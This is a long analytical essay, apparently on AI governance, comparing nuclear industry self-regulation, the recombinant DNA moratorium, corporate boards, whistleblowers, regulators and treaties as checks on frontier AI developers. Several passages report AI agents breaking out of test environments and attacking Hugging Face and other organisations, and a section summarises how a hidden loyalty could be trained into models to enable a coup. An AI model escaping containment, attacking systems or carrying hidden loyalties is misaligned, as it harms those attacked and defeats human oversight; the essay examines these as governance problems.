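INPO's grades also affect a utility's insurance, which gives even an executive who doesn't care what other executives think a reason to want good ones. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly, covers damage to plants and interruptions to their output. It reviews the grades at least once a year and charges better-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none had ever left when the commission reported. Devanney, a blogger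 who is scathing about the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. In the example above, a difference in premiums of more than 4 a year would make an indifferent utility adopt the programme.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. In 1991, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office found no evidence that the NRC was relying on evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, instead of inspecting plants itself. A utility that misled INPO could therefore still be caught by the NRC's inspectors.

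### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of these pressures because the company that ran it, Philadelphia Electric, resisted them. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining, and they told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and went to see him in Philadelphia that spring, but he found the company's managers defensive. After another inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4.

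On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional. They went to the NRC after complaining to management failed. In the company's own interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

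The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown of Peach Bottom. Pate's letter is probably the better source, since he wrote it within a year of the event and had every reason to claim credit for INPO. He wrote instead that INPO had warned the company for more than two years without stopping the reactors. The commission also describes a 5 as a grade that triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom kept running for over a year after it got one. The shutdown depended on people who were in the control room on every shift and could report to a regulator.

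INPO had more effect afterwards. That August it told the board committee that the recovery plan would leave the company's approach to running nuclear plants fundamentally unchanged, and in September it rated the plant 5 again. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, but gave way when Pate insisted. Pate complained in a letter that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and the NRC (1988) confirmed that its fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

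Philadelphia Electric looks more indifferent than adversarial. It played down its problems, but it interviewed its staff, kept the records and finally let INPO read them. A company determined to deceive would have destroyed the records or never made them, so the Peach Bottom case is little evidence of how INPO would handle such a company.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. In the three years before 2010 the figure was above 90%, according to Claims Journal. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since 1979, and quotes the NRC's chair calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

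It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused, because the presidential commission had also asked for stricter government rules and operators gained decades of experience. Every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care. Camacho mentions 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but modelling is much weaker evidence than such a comparison. Even INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives utility teams most of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for lax inspections at some plants and questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

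Much of what INPO asked of its members also made them money. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A well-run reactor is both safer and more profitable, so INPO seldom had to ask a utility to choose between safety and profit.

Newer companies are less keen. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another company said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans to cut its own inspections, and its chair justifies the cuts partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture.

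### Who keeps a promise to police itself?

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) suggests that cutting inspections of facilities because they promise to regulate themselves could be a mistake. The study examined which facilities kept that promise, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

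One possible explanation for the result about threats is that a facility that promises something to escape a penalty has all it wanted as soon as it makes the promise. Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional deterrence. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short adds that activists can monitor companies too.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, an earlier study by the same pair, Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but only among those with clean records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of facilities that made the commitment. Together, the two studies suggest that a company's promise to regulate itself reduces the scrutiny that helps make the company keep it. Facilities chose whether to commit, so some of the differences between them may have existed beforehand.

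### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The recombinant DNA moratorium, which Bostrom and colleagues gave as an example of deference, had no inspectors. On 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes the first as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Berg and his colleagues also urged caution about joining other animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask anyone to stop.

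The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says it was "universally observed".

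Several things made the moratorium easy to observe. The technique was about a year old, so few laboratories had mastered it. The people doing the work faced the danger first, and Berg had already put off one of his experiments because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. The wait lasted a few months, and scientists could do other research in the meantime. Cheating would have brought little reward, because scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed the breach.

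That last reason doesn't apply to a government working in secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* explains that the Soviet government decided around 1969 to build a large weapons programme on new biotechnologies, and adopted recombinant DNA to create new strains of bacteria and viruses. A photograph held by the National Library of Medicine shows a Soviet delegation at Asilomar. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the moratorium, but nobody was checking, so "universally observed" can only mean that no breach came to light.

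The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued guidelines in 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The strictest level required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. It could not enforce them on companies that funded their own research.

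By then there was much more to gain. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford University had applied for a patent on gene cloning on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi treats this as a mistake, but the laboratory kept working with the clones after discovering it on 4 February, and only later destroyed them. An observer in another laboratory there wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

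Critics also object that the scientists chose the question to suit themselves. The biologist David Baltimore opened the conference by setting aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, but he was not on the final list. His group argued that scientists alone should not decide who benefits from genetic engineering and who bears the risks. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in less than four days. It also limited the discussion to accidents by well-meaning scientists, so the conference did not address the people most likely to misuse the technique on purpose.

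### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

INPO and the moratorium had little in common as organisations, but they shared five conditions that made restraint easier to keep up.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | DNA researchers, 1974–75 | Frontier developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 utilities around 2010 | Few laboratories had the technique | Met in the US, unmet worldwide |
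| Shared fate | One accident could stop the industry | An escape could harm researchers and bring new laws | Unknown |
| Peers can see violations | Staff from other utilities inspect | Publishing exposes the experiment | Mostly unmet |
| Credible penalty | Dearer insurance, or a shutdown | Lost reputation, and perhaps funding | Unmet for voluntary promises |
| Little gain from cheating | Safer plants usually earn more | A few months' head start | Unmet |

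Six companies signed the White House Accord, far fewer than belong to INPO, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer stayed out. American utilities, by contrast, never had to worry that a foreign reactor would take their customers while they fixed a safety problem. Members of a small group can notice and punish cheating more easily, but they can also more easily agree on rules that suit themselves, so the group still needs goodwill.

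It is harder to judge whether AI companies share a fate. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, all six signatories accepted new promises, which suggests that they expected to share the blame. But most utilities in 1979 had captive local customers, whereas an AI company's customers can move to a rival, so a bad accident at one developer could bring the others business, at least if the industry survived it. A shared fate can make up for a lack of concern for other people, since even an indifferent company will protect an industry it needs, but the companies still have to agree that disaster is a real risk. Three Mile Island convinced every utility of that at once, while an AI developer that thinks disaster unlikely won't see its fate as tied to its rivals'.

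Peer inspection would be difficult to copy. American reactors use a small number of known designs, so an inspector from one plant can judge another plant. Frontier developers have not agreed on what a safely run training project looks like, and they want to hide their training methods from each other. Michael Bromwich, who regulated offshore drilling after the 2010 spill, told the oil spill commission that fear of exposing proprietary technology could defeat an INPO for oil companies. Independent evaluators avoid some of this problem, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Accord's planned auditors may see more, depending on their contracts.

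Peer inspection also requires some goodwill. An inspector on loan from a utility may have his own plant inspected next year by the staff he is inspecting now, so two utilities indifferent to safety could agree to go easy on each other. INPO's permanent staff and the NRC's separate inspections make such a bargain riskier. Six AI companies reviewing one another, with no regulator checking the results, would have to trust that none of them were making such bargains.

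A penalty does the most to replace goodwill, because even a company that cares only about money will try to avoid losing it. The Accord has no penalties and doesn't tie a company's insurance to the audit. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers only reactor owners' losses on site, but it uses INPO's grades to set its discounts, so they reward good practice across the whole plant. An AI insurer that based its premiums on a demanding audit could reward precautions in roughly the same way, including precautions against harms far larger than it could pay for. This would work only if the audit was good and developers needed the insurance. The US government can stop a developer, since it has already made Anthropic suspend two models over export controls, but it is unknown whether it would do so over a broken safety promise.

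The biggest difference is the gain from cheating. A biologist who waited for Asilomar lost a few months, and a utility that followed INPO's advice usually ended up with a more productive plant. But in Gan's model of the AI race, the commercial prize accounts for most of the gap between how fast labs go and how fast they would jointly choose to go. The insulin race suggests how quickly such a prize can matter. The breach in San Francisco came only two years after Asilomar, in the same small field. An indifferent developer would need less policing if the prize were smaller or the companies shared it. Because the prize is so large, the penalty for cheating has to be large too, and someone the companies don't control has to be willing to impose it.

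## Can boards, employees or governments be relied on to enforce a plan?

When planners doubt a company's motives, they usually give somebody else the power to stop it. In the hypothetical pledge between companies A, B and C, C's board might have to approve any further training after a warning sign, its engineers might agree to report a breach, or a regulator might have the right to shut the training down. The plan can then work even if C is indifferent, as long as whoever is supposed to enforce it is not.

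A plan that relies on a guardian, such as a board, employees or a government, still assumes good intentions, but on the guardian's part. The replacement test should therefore be repeated for the guardian, supposing first that it is indifferent and then that it is adversarial. Even a benign guardian has to find out what the company is doing and keep its power after using it, and OpenAI's board had trouble with both.

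### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control of the business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

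Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, she and McCauley concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate. Their successors on the board disagreed with this account, citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries it.

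Profit probably mattered. Employees would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot. But the directors explained so little that staff who cared only about the mission also had reason to be angry, and we can't separate the two motives from one episode. The episode does show that the board's power depended on people who could leave. More virtuous directors would have faced the same threat, so the plan had always depended on the goodwill of the staff and Microsoft.

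When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, the directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

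These powers are formally stronger than those of most company boards. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so in most disputes they would be overseeing themselves. However, two outside officials can enforce the conditions. OpenAI also remains unlisted for now. According to Basu, Altman said in September 2026 that the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

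### What Anthropic's Trust can do

Anthropic tried to solve the problem by giving an independent body power over its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" members who select and remove a growing portion of the board, and eventually a majority. The outside lawyers who helped design the trust trace it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

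According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust was entitled to four of the board's seven seats by October 2026. One of the four was vacant, and without it the Trust had no majority. If the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, the vote would have tied, and the chief executive breaks ties.

Later that month Anthropic set out a new arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the American public. It divides the votes as follows:

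| Class of share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no vote on general matters |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
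| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The Trust can replace most of the board. This is its main power, and a considerable one, because a board can dismiss a chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. Outside shareholders also can't outvote the founders, which should help if investors lose patience with expensive precautions. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for that patience.

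It is less clear what happens when the Trust and the founders disagree. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust on terms Anthropic had not published. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the private trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) read the share filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

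That override would be useful if the trustees lost interest in safety or came under someone else's control, because they choose their own successors and could otherwise keep appointing like-minded people. But if the founders were the problem, they could use it to weaken the Trust just when the plan needed it, provided they first won over the staff. In a serious dispute, the employees might therefore decide the outcome, much as they did at OpenAI, but by voting instead of threatening to resign.

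Trustees with no financial interest have one less reason to neglect safety, but they may still not care about it or know enough to challenge an engineer who says a model is ready. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The public can't step in if the trustees do nothing, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes.

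### Ten worried people in a careless company

Employees know more than trustees and often find out first. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to work out how much they could achieve at different kinds of AI developer. The most careful developer goes ahead only when it can make a strong case that its system is safe. A rushed but reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but accepts a lot of risk because it fears its rivals. In his most pessimistic scenario, the developer is rushed and unreasonable. It occasionally talks about AI risk, but only about ten of its employees are really worried that its models might turn against people.

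These ten employees have little political capital. They can act because the company, like many start-ups, lets people work on projects they think are worthwhile, and because tolerating them is less trouble than firing them. Anything they do must use few resources and hardly inconvenience their colleagues.

Other researchers disputed how much of the company's computing power this leaves. If the company has 1,000 researchers, ten of them might expect 1% of it. Shlegeris had suggested 3%, because many of their requests would be easy to justify for other reasons. One critic thought 0.3% more likely, because the company would consider their work less useful than everybody else's. Another pointed out that OpenAI probably never gave its "superalignment" team even 3%. OpenAI had promised that team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but disbanded the team within a year.

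A more basic objection was that almost everything useful causes some inconvenience. Even a small change to a large software system can break something, and the ten would have to keep asking busy colleagues for information. One critic conceded that a well-chosen ten might achieve something, but doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would. A defender of Shlegeris's scenario agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. The plan therefore depends on having such people as well as on the employer remaining merely indifferent, since an adversarial employer would identify the ten and give them harmless work.

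Employees are poorly placed to stop a company, but they may be very good at reporting what it does. Only one of them needs to speak up, so a report becomes more likely as more of them know about a breach, just as the unilateralist's curse makes a dangerous action more likely as the number of well-meaning developers grows. If each of ten employees independently has a 20% chance of reporting a serious breach, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But fear can affect all ten at once, and if a colleague's dismissal cuts each one's chance to 5%, the chance of any report falls to about 40%.

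Leaving has a similar drawback. Shlegeris usually advises worried employees to stay if their company has very few safety staff, though he makes exceptions for people whose skills suit other work. A public resignation can warn outsiders, but if the most conscientious people keep resigning, those who remain will be the least likely to object.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Business Standard carries the opening of the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's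 models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising concerns. He also conceded that it needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its research. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the story, includes his reply and adds that, according to employees, Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Brockman signed the White House Accord for OpenAI on the day the report came out.

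The emails don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks. Companies receive many warnings about harms that never happen, and executives may honestly have thought this was one of them. But a reporting channel does little good if the person who receives the reports is responsible for the release date. The Foundation's safety committee could have halted a release, and if employees had had the right to write to it directly, the warning would have reached people with less interest in the schedule.

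A few days later David Robinson, who had left OpenAI after more than three years, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic*. He had helped draft the company's framework for handling risks and had overseen safety reports for 12 frontier releases, so he seems unlikely to have misunderstood the process. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), he wrote that the company hurried from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary, and that AI labs should copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power.

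OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company attributes the dismissals to the findings of an internal investigation (CNA, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026).

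Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because the IT department had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and that she reported it within minutes.

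OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, whose jobs required them to talk to outsiders, in a dispute about what they could say. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company does need to protect secrets that could help a careless rival. But the dispute exposes a problem for any plan that relies on insiders. If the rules are unclear, an honest company may punish useful cooperation by mistake, and a dishonest one can do it on purpose and give the same explanation. The three asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to keep Altman's promise of employee-like access for evaluators. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to limit that access.

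### What the law protects

California has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give regular updates to anyone who uses it. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

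The Californian protection is limited. The Act defines catastrophic risk as involving events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who thinks the monitoring is sloppy may not be able to say that it creates a danger of that size. An employee outside the safety team may notice the problem first but not qualify for protection. The protection also doesn't oblige anyone to act on a warning, so the two employees in the *Times* report could have had perfect legal protection and still received the same answer about the release date.

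Employees' strongest power is still the threat to leave together, which OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to get their chief executive reinstated. Employees might use the same threat to stop a dangerous training run, but a plan that relies on this assumes that most of them would care more about stopping it than about the value of their shares. The threat will also weaken as AI systems take over more of the work, because companies will need their engineers less.

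### The European Commission's first test

A government doesn't need the company's permission to act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, evaluate them, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. It may soon use some of these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies because of attacks by their AI agents in summer 2026. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

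The AI Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and the models broke out while the companies were testing them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that sources had told Bloomberg the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt. If the Act applies only once a company releases a model, it can't enforce a plan to stop training a dangerous one.

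The maximum fine for companies of this size is 3% of yearly sales. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a year at that rate would expose it to a fine of about $2 billion, and it had $131 billion on hand. An indifferent company would rather pay the fine if it expected a safety delay to cost more. Losing access to the European market would hurt far more, so the Commission's willingness to restrict a model probably matters more than the size of its fines.

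*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) doubts that the EU AI Act's institutions are ready. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and a voluntary code of practice, which industry helps to shape, and it splits enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Supervising AI agents also takes expertise that governments struggle to afford. In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. These problems can arise without any official wishing anyone harm, because a regulator that is merely indifferent can also act late.

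### Capture without corruption

Regulatory capture can happen for equally ordinary reasons. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $2 billion a year and be worth $50 a year to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion a year and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has a reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars weakening it, while nobody else has a reason to spend more than $50 defending it. The economist George Stigler argued similarly in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their benefit.

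Governments are less reliable enforcers when they depend on the companies they regulate for expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation in 2020 blamed, among other things, "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency. AI regulators depend on developers at least as heavily. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, 15 said industry gains influence through agenda-setting. A company that decides which questions officials discuss may be able to influence policy without bribery.

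In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

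Companies often draft legislation, and a company that wanted no regulation could have drafted nothing. The leaked bill's court requirement is the more serious problem, because results as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's own biological weapons studies would be unlikely to satisfy a judge, and the model could then be released.

The same requirement looks much better if the government is the party that nobody trusts. The Trump administration had restricted frontier models that summer with few clear rules, and a judge could protect a company from an official who wanted to punish it. American drug law addresses distrust of both companies and the government. It makes the manufacturer prove that a drug is safe and effective, but lets it challenge a refusal in court. An AI bill could do the same, so that ambiguous evidence would delay a release instead of permitting it.

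### When the guardian is the danger

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power with very few accomplices.

Anyone who has tried to seize a country has needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow the orders, officials have to keep the offices running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and his co-authors think AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

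1. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
2. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models that it helps to build. The loyalty might stay hidden until those models were running important parts of the government or the army.
3. A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan a takeover and develop weapons while everyone else made do with weaker ones.

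This is a problem for plans that give a single guardian control of frontier AI, because a government that can stop every other developer may end up as the only one with the best models. Making AI reliably do what its operator wants doesn't solve the problem, since such an AI would be very useful to an operator who wants to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training models to refuse such requests, auditing them for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several institutions. Sharing access adds a risk of its own, because each additional institution is another place from which somebody could steal or misuse the system.

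### Do divided powers need good officials?

Defenders of constitutional government reasonably reply that nobody has to find a benign guardian if several self-interested ones can stop each other. James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", turning Hume's advice about knaves into a design for a government. A judge may strike down an unlawful order to protect the court's authority, and an opposition politician may expose a scandal to win an election.

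South Korea's legislature and Constitutional Court enforced limits on President Yoon Suk Yeol after he declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 members had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The court removed Yoon from office the following April. Many of the members who voted had obvious political reasons to oppose him, and the system worked whether or not they also had good intentions.

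But the court also credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Davidson and his co-authors worry about losing that reluctance. If obedient machines had sealed the building, the members might not have been able to vote. So dividing power among offices reduces the need for good officials, as long as the offices still depend on many people who can refuse orders.

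Checks and balances work better against an adversarial government than an indifferent one. Courts can stop a president who exceeds his powers, but they usually can't make a legislature regulate a technology it would rather leave alone. Every extra veto also makes a new safety law harder to pass, which helps a company that wants to continue as it is.

Much therefore depends on what happens when the guardians do nothing. Suppose a regulator, an outside auditor and a board committee each have an independent 50% chance of recognising a dangerous model and objecting. They stop its release 12.5% of the time if all three must object to block it, but 87.5% of the time if all three must approve it. Requiring unanimous approval will also hold back more harmless models and let a malicious guardian sell its approval, so companies would need a way to appeal. The 87.5% figure depends on the three judging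 independently. If they all rely on test results that the company supplies, one false result can mislead all three.

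## What happens when a party cheats in secret?

A false test result can mislead several guardians at once, and a government that secretly breaks an agreement can likewise mislead every other signatory. The harm depends partly on the plan, because some plans still work when one party cheats and others fail completely.

### How many cheats a plan can bear

Suppose 20 parties agree not to train models beyond some limit, and each has an independent 98% chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Raising that to 95% would require each party to be about 99.7% reliable. Having fewer parties helps less if the agreement has to last for years. Two governments that each have a 98% chance of complying in any given year have the same 67% chance of both complying for a decade.

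Whether one breach matters depends on how the parties' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall, so that stretch determines how safe everyone is. Economists call this kind of protection a *weakest-link* good. Air pollution, by contrast, depends on total emissions. If one of 20 equal polluters ignores an agreement to cut emissions, the other 19 still achieve 95% of the planned cut.

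AI safety could resemble either one. If any model beyond the limit could cause a catastrophe, one cheater is enough, just as a malicious buyer of DNA needs only one careless supplier. But if the main danger is that the whole field moves too fast for safety research, a small cheater far behind the frontier does much less harm. A planner can sometimes make the first problem more like the second by ensuring that a cheater has too few resources to build anything dangerous.

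### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists know exactly how many traitors a group can tolerate for at least one kind of task. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others an order. The loyal generals must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. Traitors can say anything, including different things to different people.

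If nobody can sign a message, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when there are more than three times as many generals as traitors. A group of 20 can therefore tolerate six traitors, a group of six can tolerate one, and a group of three can't tolerate any. Suppose that in a group of three, A commands and tells B to stop, but C tells B that A's order was to carry on. Either A is a traitor who sent two different orders, or C is lying about the order it got. B hears the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which of them is the traitor. A fourth general would give B a third report, and B could then go with the majority.

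Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, because a commander who sends conflicting orders leaves proof. This is a decent argument for making AI commitments publicly and in writing, so that no party can describe them differently to different partners.

The one-third limit doesn't carry over to treaties, though. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" is about how loyal generals can agree on a plan despite traitors, but a secret cheat often benefits when the honest parties agree. If A and B agree to stop training and then stop, C can gain on them by continuing in secret. A signature also proves only who made a statement, so C can sign a false report. And the theorem takes the number of traitors as given, while inspections and penalties can change how many parties cheat.

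### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly a treaty can fail when nobody checks compliance. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. The treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

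The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology business and did make some medical products. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

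In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, an expert on the subject, found the meat story plausible. He changed his mind after leading an investigation in Russia in the early 1990s, which showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. His earlier view was reasonable, because without access to the site, an honest expert had to choose between two explanations that both fitted much of the evidence.

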